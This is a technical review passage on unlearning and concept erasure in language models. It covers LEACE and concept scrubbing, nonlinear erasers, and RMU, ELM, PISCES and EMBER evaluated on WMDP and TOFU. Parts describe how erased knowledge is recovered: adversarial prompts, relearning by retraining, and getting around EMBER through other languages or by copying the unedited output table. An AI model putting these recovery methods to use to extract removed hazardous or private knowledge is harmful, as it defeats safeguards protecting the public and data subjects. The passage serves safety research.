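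*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used TOFU to compare six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It measured Forget Quality, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a model's behaviour on the deleted questions resembles that of the retrained model. The score compares only outputs, so it is a limited test of whether the two models are equivalent.

Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Their Forget Quality dropped below 0.01 when the model had to forget 20 authors, so the researchers stress-tested only the other four methods, which change the weights. One of these four, RMU, redirects the model's activations on the unwanted text. The stress tests used the 40 questions about just two authors. One language model wrote eight kinds of adversarial prompts, and another judged how much of the deleted answer each response revealed.

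| Method | Forget Quality | Responses that revealed deleted information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

The responses revealed details from the authors' biographies. For example, although the SimNPO model had an almost perfect Forget Quality score, it gave one author's birthplace in the exact words of the deleted record.

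These recovery rates are less reliable than they look. The judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person who checked ten of the responses agreed with the judge model on seven. Of the other three, two had been counted as leaks but were plausible wrong answers, and one was a real leak that scored just under the threshold.

Guessing is a bigger problem. The recovered birthplace was Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the author's name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The unlearned models should be compared with a model trained only on the other 198 authors and attacked in the same way. If that model also scored around 70%, unlearning would have worked far better than the table suggests, but if it scored 20%, the methods would have removed very little. Forty questions are also too few for Forget Quality to detect small differences between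 two models.

If most of the recovery is genuine, though, real facts are probably even harder to delete. Models learn about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, as with the birthdays that Deeb and Roger managed to remove, so this information should be among the easier kinds to delete.

Ordinary questions revealed much less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any tricks. Only 2.95% of the responses revealed the answer, and none did in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The researchers measured leaks by word overlap instead of with the judge model, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

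### When suppression is enough

A low leak rate on ordinary questions may be all a developer needs. The relearning test and the experiments on neurons both require access to a model's weights, or at least a way to train it. People who use a model through a website can't reset its neurons, and often can't see its probabilities either. The company that runs it can also filter the outputs, watch for repeated extraction attempts, and block a new kind of attack once it becomes known.

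Some complaints are only about what a model outputs. A novelist who objects that a chatbot recites her book, for example, mainly wants it to stop. Shankar and colleagues accordingly rate suppression as a sufficient defence for copyrighted text. For memorized personal data they ask for at least a weakened internal representation, and for hazardous knowledge they ask for true forgetting. Bogen and colleagues likewise think suppression may satisfy some laws, depending on details such as whether the information emerges in normal use or only under unusual, adversarial use.

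Complete removal may not be desirable for a system as a whole. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognize Spider-Man to block pictures of him. A company that removed him from its image model might still have to train the filter on him.

Suppression is a weaker defence against people who put in some effort. The attacks on the TOFU models used only prompts, and Shankar and colleagues consider suppression adequate against casual extraction attempts but not against a determined, systematic search. Suppression also does not comply with a law that requires a developer to remove certain data from the training set, however rarely the data appear in the outputs. Lawyers still disagree about whether the European right to erasure applies to trained models in this way.

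The case for suppression also depends on the weights staying private. A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies that other people already have. A developer who wants to remove a fact from a model with public weights therefore needs to make it unrecoverable before the release.

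## Erasing a concept from activations: LEACE and concept scrubbing

The concepts LEACE erases are labels on inputs, such as the gender of the person a biography describes or the part of speech of each word in a text. Unlike a fact triple, such a label doesn't correspond to a single question, so erasing it doesn't target a particular answer. For example, deleting the Space Needle's location from a model hardly affects whether its activations reveal that a text is about Seattle. If the label "about Seattle" is erased from the activations instead, any facts the weights store about the tower remain unchanged.

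Experiments can't fully confirm that a deleted fact is irrecoverable, but researchers can prove that no linear classifier can recover an erased label from a model's activations.

### Linear guardedness

Let X be an activation vector and Z its label. A linear classifier computes a vector of class scores, b + WX, where b is a vector and W is a matrix. If W is zero, the classifier ignores the activation and always gives the same scores. X linearly guards Z if, for every loss that is convex in the scores, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant one. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several score vectors is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

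*LEACE* proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. To see that equal means are enough, take any linear classifier and any convex loss L. Averaging the scores within each class can only lower the expected loss:

E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)]

If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is E[L(b + Wμ, Z)], which is the loss of a constant guess. So no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess.

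For the converse, suppose that a constant guess is the best linear classifier under cross-entropy. That guess gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. No change to W improves on it, so the derivative of the loss with respect to W must be zero, which means that for every class

E[(pᵢ − Zᵢ)X] = 0

where Zᵢ is 1 for inputs in class i and 0 for the rest. Since E[ZᵢX] equals pᵢ times the mean of class i, this gives pᵢμ = pᵢ·E[X | class i], so each class mean equals the overall mean.

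The same condition has a third form. The covariance between coordinate j of the activation and the indicator Zᵢ is

Cov(Xⱼ, Zᵢ) = pᵢ(E[Xⱼ | class i] − E[Xⱼ])

These covariances form the cross-covariance matrix, which is zero exactly when the class means are equal. Erasing a concept so that linear classifiers can't detect it therefore means making this matrix zero.

The guarantee covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose that along some axis women's activations are −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, while men's are 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are zero, so a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of women and men would learn to make the same prediction for everyone. But a rule that guesses "man" for every positive value and "woman" for every negative one would be right two-thirds of the time.

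### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many transformations make the class means equal, including one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE chooses the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance, among those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − A⁻¹PA(x − μ)

The matrix A whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. P then projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations correlate with the label. A⁻¹ undoes the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. The whitening uses the inverse of the activations' covariance, as ROME's update does.

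Fitting A, P and μ requires labelled examples, but the fitted formula works on new, unlabelled inputs. For a label with k classes, it removes at most k − 1 directions (one for a binary gender label), because the differences between the class means and the overall mean, weighted by class frequency, add up to zero.

Earlier methods mostly used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point in a chosen subspace. This is the best choice if the subspace is fixed in advance, but linear guardedness only determines which directions the projection must flatten. It doesn't determine the subspace the points end up in, so LEACE can choose it. The resulting projection is usually oblique, meaning it moves points at a slant.

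An example from the paper shows that LEACE can erase a label with a smaller change to the data than an orthogonal projection makes. Let x₁ be −1 or 1 at random, let the label z be −1 or 1 independently of x₁, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ contains information about z. An orthogonal projection erases this information by setting x₂ to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets x₂ equal to x₁, which is independent of z, with a mean squared change of 1.

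*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also uses this freedom, deriving an oblique projection that removes the activations' covariance with the unwanted label but keeps their covariance with a label needed for a task.

### Seventeen dimensions instead of 360

The best-known earlier method is INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. In an experiment to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always choosing the most common one.

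The choice of eraser affects what researchers conclude about a model. In one experiment, they erased part of speech from a single layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in words. With INLP, the damage was greatest at layer 6. With LEACE, BERT was only mildly affected up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. INLP removes nearly half of a layer's dimensions, so it's hard to attribute the damage it causes to the loss of one concept.

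### Gender in short biographies

LEACE's main test of fairness used short biographies labelled with a profession and a binary gender. The researchers erased gender from BERT's final-layer embedding of each biography, after which logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasure also reduced the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference, for each profession, between the share of women and the share of men in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. The root mean square of the gap over all professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

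Much of this improvement depended on keeping the original profession classifier. When the researchers refitted it to the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the gain. LEACE makes the average embeddings of women and men equal over all biographies, not within each profession. Women and men are unevenly distributed over the professions, so the average embeddings of female and male nurses can still differ, and a refitted classifier can use that difference.

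### Erasing a concept at every layer

Erasing a label at one layer doesn't keep it out of the next. The next layer is nonlinear and its attention draws on other words, so it may be able to work out the label again. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer:

1. Run labelled text through the model as far as the input to the first layer.
2. Fit LEACE to those activations and apply it.
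3. Run the layer on the erased activations, which gives the input to the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the final layer.

The order is essential because erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations in all later layers. If the researchers fitted all the erasers to the original model at once, each later eraser would equalize class means for activations that the scrubbed model never produces. MEMIT reruns its prompts after each edited layer for a similar reason. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which scrubs speakers' gender from speech recognition models, also explains that the layers can't be processed in parallel.

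INLP did not work for this because applying it at several layers made the model output gibberish. LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen some vectors, and in early experiments the activations in certain models grew without limit. The researchers solved this by blending in an orthogonal projection wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased.

### Language models without parts of speech

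*LEACE* used scrubbing to estimate how much language models rely on part of speech. The researchers tagged text automatically, fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and tested on another 4 million. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal method that also achieves linear guardedness, and with erasing a random subspace of the same size. The figures are bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better:

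| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
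| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The researchers see this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They add that SAL alone would have overstated the effect, because it does more damage to other information.

LEACE probably overstates it too. The last column shows a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context. After scrubbing, the two largest Pythia models did much worse than this baseline, and the smallest did slightly worse. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than the baseline, so scrubbing must also have damaged other information or produced activations that later layers could not use. The random control can't rule this out, because a few random directions among thousands usually contain little of the activations' variance, while the directions for part of speech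 may contain a lot. Erasing another label of similar size would have been a fairer comparison.

### Narrower concepts

Part of speech is among the broadest concepts in language, so *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran such a test on small English-to-Japanese translation models trained from scratch. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. In the test sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly, while a subnetwork, which they found by switching off some of the weights, translated 91.4% correctly.

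Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero, but scrubbing only the boundaries involved in describing indirect objects reduced it much less. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork relied partly on a shortcut that does not use the grammar. It's also possible that some information about the indirect-object boundaries survived in nonlinear form. They checked the removal only with linear probes, and counted a sentence as recovered only if the probe labelled every word correctly. That almost never happened, but a probe that labelled most of the words correctly would also have failed.

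A second test attached the phrases to subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". Scrubbing the information about phrases attached to direct objects made the subnetwork considerably more accurate on these sentences, especially when it had to turn them into logical formulas. General damage to the model would be unlikely to improve its accuracy, so this is good evidence that scrubbing can target a narrow concept.

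Scrubbing mostly did little damage to other abilities. The researchers tested whether a linear probe could still translate individual words from the encoder's activations. After they scrubbed phrase boundaries, the probe's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full model, but from 88.0% to 81.2% in one subnetwork. The models had six layers and a vocabulary of fewer than 800 content words, so the results may not carry over to a concept like Seattle in a large model.

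### What nonlinear classifiers still find

LEACE equalizes the classes' mean activations but leaves most other differences between the classes in place. For example, if one class has activations of −1 and 1 and the other has −2 and 2, both means are 0, but squaring an activation always identifies its class.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to a layer halfway through each of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They then trained a small neural network to predict the erased label, which was gender, the safety of a response, or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Averaged over the three concepts, the network's accuracy was still 18 to 19 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common class. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, so the remaining information was mostly about gender and safety.

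MANCE, their own method, trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in the direction that most weakens the probe's prediction. It moves activations only along directions in which similar, unedited activations vary, because other directions could produce activations unlike those the model normally produces. It retrains the probe every eight rounds, since removing the most obvious signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and also removes the largest difference between the classes' covariances.

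They also tracked accuracy on a second label that the erasure was supposed to preserve, such as profession when the target was gender. When they allowed that accuracy to fall by at most 3 points, MANCE++ reduced average leakage to 0.0 points across the 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept in which it stayed within the limit. A similar procedure without the restriction on directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it is correlated with profession. MANCE++ erased gender to chance level in only 3 of the 13 models with a limit of 1 point, but in 12 with a limit of 5 points.

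The score of 0.0 is optimistic, partly because for each combination the researchers reported the step of the procedure at which measured leakage was closest to chance. This pushes the average towards zero. They also measured leakage with a small two-layer network, and a stronger classifier might recover more. They describe the results as measurements rather than guarantees.

### The price of complete erasure

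Erasure can guard against every classifier only if the erased activations are statistically independent of the label. Several earlier methods tried to achieve this by mapping activations into a richer feature space and erasing the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this blocks linear classifiers in the new space but not classifiers that combine the new features nonlinearly.

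Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to minimize HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable choice of features, is zero only when two variables are independent. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, the best earlier method they tested left gender predictable with accuracy 8 points above chance, while Obliviator reduced this to chance. But when Obliviator had no access to the profession labels, profession could be predicted from its output with only about 56% accuracy, according to a later comparison by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham.

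Part of that damage may come from the model. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less damage to embeddings from newer models. Using profession labels to guide the erasure, they removed gender completely from the embeddings of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and lost only a little accuracy in predicting profession. They suggest that the trade-off reflects how a particular model mixes the two attributes, not necessarily a link between them in the world.

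Some loss is unavoidable, though. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the erased activations contain no information about the concept, the information they keep about the original activations is at most

H(X | concept)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the original activation X once the concept is known. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for women and two for men. Identifying one of them takes 2 bits, one of which is the gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit. It can reach that limit by pairing each woman's activation with one of the men's and sending both to the same output.

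The pairing works because both groups have the same pattern of probabilities. If women's two activations had probabilities of 90% and 10%, while men's had probabilities of 50% each, no such pairing would hide gender. An eraser could still hide it by choosing some outputs at random, but it would lose more of the other information. The paper's method also assumes a finite set of possible activations with known probabilities, which researchers have to estimate for real embeddings.

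Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim for the same limit with two networks. An encoder compresses the activation into a vector z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from z and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it, and they use a penalty based on HSIC to remove any trace that remains. They prove that if the reconstruction is exact and z is independent of the concept, z keeps as much information as perfect erasure allows.

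On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, their method kept about 74% accuracy on profession while gender could be predicted at close to chance. That is much better than Obliviator and only a few points below LEACE's 77.3%, although the set-ups differ. For Llama, profession accuracy was about 81%, but a classifier could still predict gender about 63% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. That assumption is false for the biographies, where some professions have many more women than others. Simai and colleagues report simulations suggesting that small violations do only a little harm, and they acknowledge that training may not reach the conditions the theorem requires.

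*LEACE* gives a deeper reason to doubt that any general method can guarantee erasure. In the worst case, activations could contain the label in encrypted form. A classifier without the key would do no better than chance, so the label would look erased, but a network with the key could still use it. The researchers suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and conjecture that nobody can efficiently block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information unless they know in detail how the data was generated. Ordinary training gives a model no obvious reason to encrypt a concept such as gender, so this worst case may never occur in practice.

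Most of these nonlinear methods are also hard to use for scrubbing. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case the model's next layer can't take it as input. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) deliberately keeps fewer dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the concept is to recover. MANCE preserves the number of dimensions but takes about eight minutes to erase gender from one layer, compared with seconds for LEACE.

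### Erasing a concept before training

*LEACE* also suggests scrubbing a concept during training, so that the network learns to work without it. The paper leaves open whether the network would instead learn to get around the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, used LEACE to remove all linear information about the correct class from training images, then trained image classifiers on them. The networks learned consistently more slowly and their final loss was higher, and making them wider hardly helped. But they still learned, so they must have used nonlinear information.

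Stronger erasure sometimes helped networks predict the class. QLEACE gives every class the same mean and covariance. To do so, it transforms each class differently, which can leave a new trace of the class in the image. Two modern types of network learned very slowly from these images at first. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss suddenly dropped, and it ended up lower than with the original images.

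In these experiments the erased label was also the training target, so training rewarded the networks for using any trace of it. Training would similarly reward a language model for using any trace of part of speech that remained after scrubbing, because grammar helps to predict the next word. Linear scrubbing during training would therefore probably slow the learning of such a concept without preventing it. A concept that contributes little to predicting text, such as an author's gender, might be easier to keep out.

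## Erasing a concept from the weights

The word "concept" can also mean a topic, such as uranium, or a field, such as virology. Erasing such a concept means changing the weights so that the model can no longer answer questions about it but can still answer all others. LEACE erases labels on inputs, but a topic consists largely of facts in the weights, which LEACE leaves in place.

A concept is also more than a list of triples. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, which introduced an erasure method called PISCES, illustrates this with uranium. To remove uranium with a fact editor, someone would have to list and edit every fact involving it that the model stores. Uranium is the subject of some of these facts, such as its atomic number, and the object of others, such as what Martin Klaproth discovered in 1789. ROME and MEMIT write under the subject's key, so they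 would have to edit facts under the keys for Klaproth, the Hiroshima bomb and many mines as well as uranium. Some knowledge, such as how enrichment works, hardly fits into triples, and nobody has a complete list of what a model stores.

### RMU: a random target for activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP questions. RMU fine-tunes a few neighbouring layers on forget texts about the unwanted field and retain texts about other things. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) those of the original model. RMU minimizes

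L = E‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α·E‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here u is a random direction fixed before training, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain texts. After training, later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whichever virus the text describes, so they have little information to answer with. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts c to the length of the original activation.

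RMU's target, a random direction, is unrelated to how a model that never learned the material would behave. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with a direction associated with truthfulness, and the models still unlearned the material and also scored higher on a test of truthful answers. RMU also moves the whole activation, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes it for ignoring which features carry the unwanted knowledge.

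*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) tested the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. RMU had lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 30.5% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.3% to 27.3% on its cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability, fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%, but the model's text about the erased fields became much less fluent. RMU did far worse on Llama3-8B, where biology accuracy was still 49.4% and MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. Gandikota and colleagues chose the settings for that run and were proposing a rival method, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

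Another version of the WMDP paper describes CUT, a close relative of RMU that tries to make the model ignorant of a topic. CUT pushes the model's activations in the direction that leads from those for "You are an expert at" the topic to those for "You are a novice at" it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not prevent relearning once the weights are public.

### ELM: the model as its own classifier

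ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), the method that Gandikota and colleagues propose, applies the contrast between novice and expert to the model's output probabilities. They put a prefix before each forget text, presenting it as the work of either an expert or a novice in the topic, and compare the probabilities that the original model gives to the next token. The erased model should follow

P_new(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

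By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets measures how much more the token resembles a novice's writing than an expert's according to the model's own probabilities, so no separate classifier is needed.

Suppose the text is "Natural uranium is mostly uranium-", and the original model gives the right answer, "238", a probability of 60% and "235" a probability of 20%. With the expert prefix, these probabilities are 80% and 10%, and with the novice prefix, they are 40% and 30%. If η is 1, the weight of "238" becomes 60 × 40/80 = 30 and that of "235" becomes 20 × 30/10 = 60, so the wrong answer is twice as likely as the right one. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. At that strength, a token that is only 1% less likely under the novice prefix than under the expert one loses more than 99% of its weight.

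ELM trains the model to reproduce these new probabilities on forget texts and the original ones on retain texts. It trains only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the weights of a few early layers. Training all the weights of those layers instead cut Zephyr's MMLU score to 45.2%.

Smaller models wrote gibberish about the erased topic unless they were also trained for fluency. The researchers gave the model a sentence that called the topic harmful and suggested a more enjoyable one, had the model continue from there, and then trained it on the continuation. A model trained this way learns partly to change the subject, which is closer to refusing than to not knowing. The two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did not need this step.

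On Zephyr-7B, ELM did about as well as RMU and left the model's text more fluent. Accuracy after ELM was 29.7% on biology, 27.2% on cybersecurity and 56.6% on MMLU. On Llama3-70B, ELM cut accuracy on biology from 82.4% to 32.1% and on MMLU from 77.7% to 75.7%. It erased Harry Potter less thoroughly. Llama-2-7B Chat's accuracy on four-choice questions about the books fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, compared with 51.0% after RMU.

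Gandikota and colleagues then retrained the erased Zephyr on the forget texts. Its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, regaining just over a third of what it had lost, and its cybersecurity score rose only to 29.4%. Linear probes had found almost none of the erased knowledge in the activations of either the ELM or the RMU model. Other researchers later recovered much more of it from models erased with each method, so these results are weaker evidence of removal than they seem.

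### PISCES: features in the MLP weights

RMU and ELM specify what the model should compute or output, and leave it to training to find the weights. PISCES edits the weights directly, without training the model. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its own vector, a column of the second matrix, to the layer's output. Deleting whole neurons would damage other knowledge, since one neuron can serve several concepts. PISCES therefore splits each vector into finer parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The edit has three steps:

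1. Find the features that mostly promote or suppress words about the concept, and check them by hand. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature for "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece", and rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Egyptians and Tajikistan.
2. Find the neurons whose vectors contain those features strongly. Editing every neuron would add up many small reconstruction errors.
3. Change the amount of each feature in those vectors, and write the vectors back into the matrix.

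The third step usually makes the feature negative, at 4 to 50 times the largest amount found in any neuron, rather than setting it to zero. A model that had never read about uranium would have no such feature, but the edited neurons counteract it, so the change looks more like suppression than absence, even though it is permanent.

The researchers tested five methods on eleven concepts, including uranium, golf, guns and Harry Potter, with 50 open questions about each. For relearning, they retrained each model on texts about the concept after filtering out sentences that contained the answers. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of the original model's score:

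| Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

The results for the two fact editors support the argument about uranium. AlphaEdit left most of the concept in place, while MEMIT removed more of it but did the most damage to knowledge of similar topics. On Gemma-2-2B, both editors reduced MMLU scores to about 57% of their original level. That model is a poor test of AlphaEdit, though, because AlphaEdit had also failed at ordinary fact editing on Gemma-2.

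Before relearning, the difference between RMU and PISCES on Llama was well within the margin of error. Relearning separated them and brought back everything ELM had erased. On Gemma, relearning returned ELM to 85.4% and PISCES to 51.5%. Facts about one topic are less independent than the locations of a hundred towers, so a model might work out some answers from the retraining texts. But that would help the models edited by every method, so it can't easily explain why PISCES recovered less.

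PISCES can only remove what the autoencoder has found. The paper defines a concept as a group of features, examples or words that share a property people can understand and that can be localized inside the model. Uranium barely meets that definition in Gemma, because the paper judged that all seven features it used for uranium represented nuclear matters in general, through words such as "nuclear", "radioactive" and "isotope". After the edit, Gemma kept 36.8% of its accuracy on uranium, compared with 3.8% on golf, for which every feature matched the concept. Relearning then reversed the order, raising golf to 76.9% and uranium only to 42.1%.

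The PISCES results look weaker in a retest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, where Llama could still recognize many answers that it no longer wrote. With settings tuned for open questions, its accuracy on eight concepts fell from 74.5% to 11.0% when it had to write the answer, but only from 86.2% to 76.0% when it could choose from four options. Tuning for multiple choice instead lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 51.5%.

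### EMBER: knowledge in the token embeddings

RMU, ELM and PISCES all leave the token embeddings unchanged. These are the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. The embedding of a token such as "Hogwarts" already carries information about its meaning and the words it belongs with. If erasure changes only the layers above, that information stays in the model, and retraining can use it to rebuild the erased knowledge.

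*Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, published in June 2026, tests this idea with EMBER (EMBedding ERasure), an edit to the embeddings that researchers can add to another method. EMBER takes the tokens in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated sentences, and breaks their embeddings down into directions that small groups of tokens share. It keeps the directions that are concentrated on tokens found only in the concept's sentences, and a language model checks that they really concern the concept. Each embedding e is then a concept part plus a remainder, and the edit is

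e′ = e − δ × (concept part)

With δ = 1, this removes exactly the part that EMBER found. Larger values of δ worked better, and most of the gain came only at about 50 to 100. The edit changes at most 174 tokens per concept in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

The researchers erased 18 concepts from Llama with and without EMBER. They combined it with RMU, with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress a concept's features, and with SNMF, their own editor for MLP weights. These are the percentages of correct answers in multiple choice:

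| Method | Concept | Concept after relearning | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 84.4 | – | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 76.4 | 60.4 |

The two RMU rows are the best evidence that the embeddings matter. Both models answered at chance before retraining, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. The same retraining then raised one to 70% accuracy and the other only to 47%. The improvements on Gemma were smaller, with accuracy after retraining falling from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

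It is less clear that EMBER works by removing knowledge. As a control, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the same tokens with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which removes everything specific to those tokens. Llama still answered 69.6% of the concept questions, compared with 45.8% after EMBER alone, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. With δ far above 1, EMBER pushes embeddings well past neutral, which may give the MLP layers misleading keys for the concept. Retraining would then have to undo a large displacement as well as restore the facts, and two passes through a small set of texts might not be enough.

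The paper describes two ways to get around the edit. EMBER changes English tokens, so a question in another language could still retrieve the concept. Gemma also uses the same table to read and produce tokens, but EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so someone with the weights could in principle copy the intact output table over the edited one.

### Where a topic ends

For WMDP, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Unlearning should keep general biology, such as what mitochondria do, and remove the most dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox. WMDP's proxy questions cover the level in between, which includes expert virology and methods for reconstructing viruses. The hope is that removing this level also removes the most dangerous one. To check this, Li and colleagues used 122 questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about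 the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

Choosing which knowledge to erase means judging how it might be used as well as what it is about. The benchmark mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, but includes research on viral vectors. Gene therapy needs this research, but Li and colleagues thought the public would gain little from wide access to it. They also wrote questions on chemistry but did not try to remove that knowledge from models, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

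After Li and colleagues applied their own method, CUT, Zephyr-7B did about as well as before on MMLU's college biology and college computer science, but much worse on virology and computer security, whose introductory material it was supposed to retain. CUT's retain texts were general Wikipedia articles, so training did nothing specifically to preserve basic virology. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on biology and cybersecurity, but found that CUT worked better without them, because texts so close to the target could teach the model what it was meant to forget.

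The PISCES and EMBER tests instead use questions that a language model writes about "a similar but different domain", such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter or basketball for soccer. These questions detect damage to similar topics but can miss damage to knowledge that overlaps with the erased topic. Gemma kept 91.8% of its accuracy on topics similar to uranium, although PISCES had edited features for nuclear matters in general. If most of those questions concerned other metals, the score would be weak evidence that Gemma still knew about reactors or plutonium. Gemma kept only about 63% of its accuracy on topics similar to cannabis and 65% on topics similar to guns.

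The loss of accuracy on similar topics also depends on the form of the question. With RMU tuned for multiple choice, Llama's accuracy on these topics fell from 92.4% to 78.0% when it chose from four options, but from 79.3% to 44.9% when it had to write the answer. Adding EMBER raised the written-answer score to 56.4%, still far below the original 79.3%.

Words that belong to several topics show how far the effects of erasure spread. After SNMF and EMBER erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still described Prince Harry correctly, but when asked who the main character in *Harry Potter* is, it requested more context. After Valentine's Day was erased from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it defined romance as a style of music and got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Answers broke down mainly for words used mostly in texts about the erased concept,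 and this also happened with methods that do not change the embeddings.

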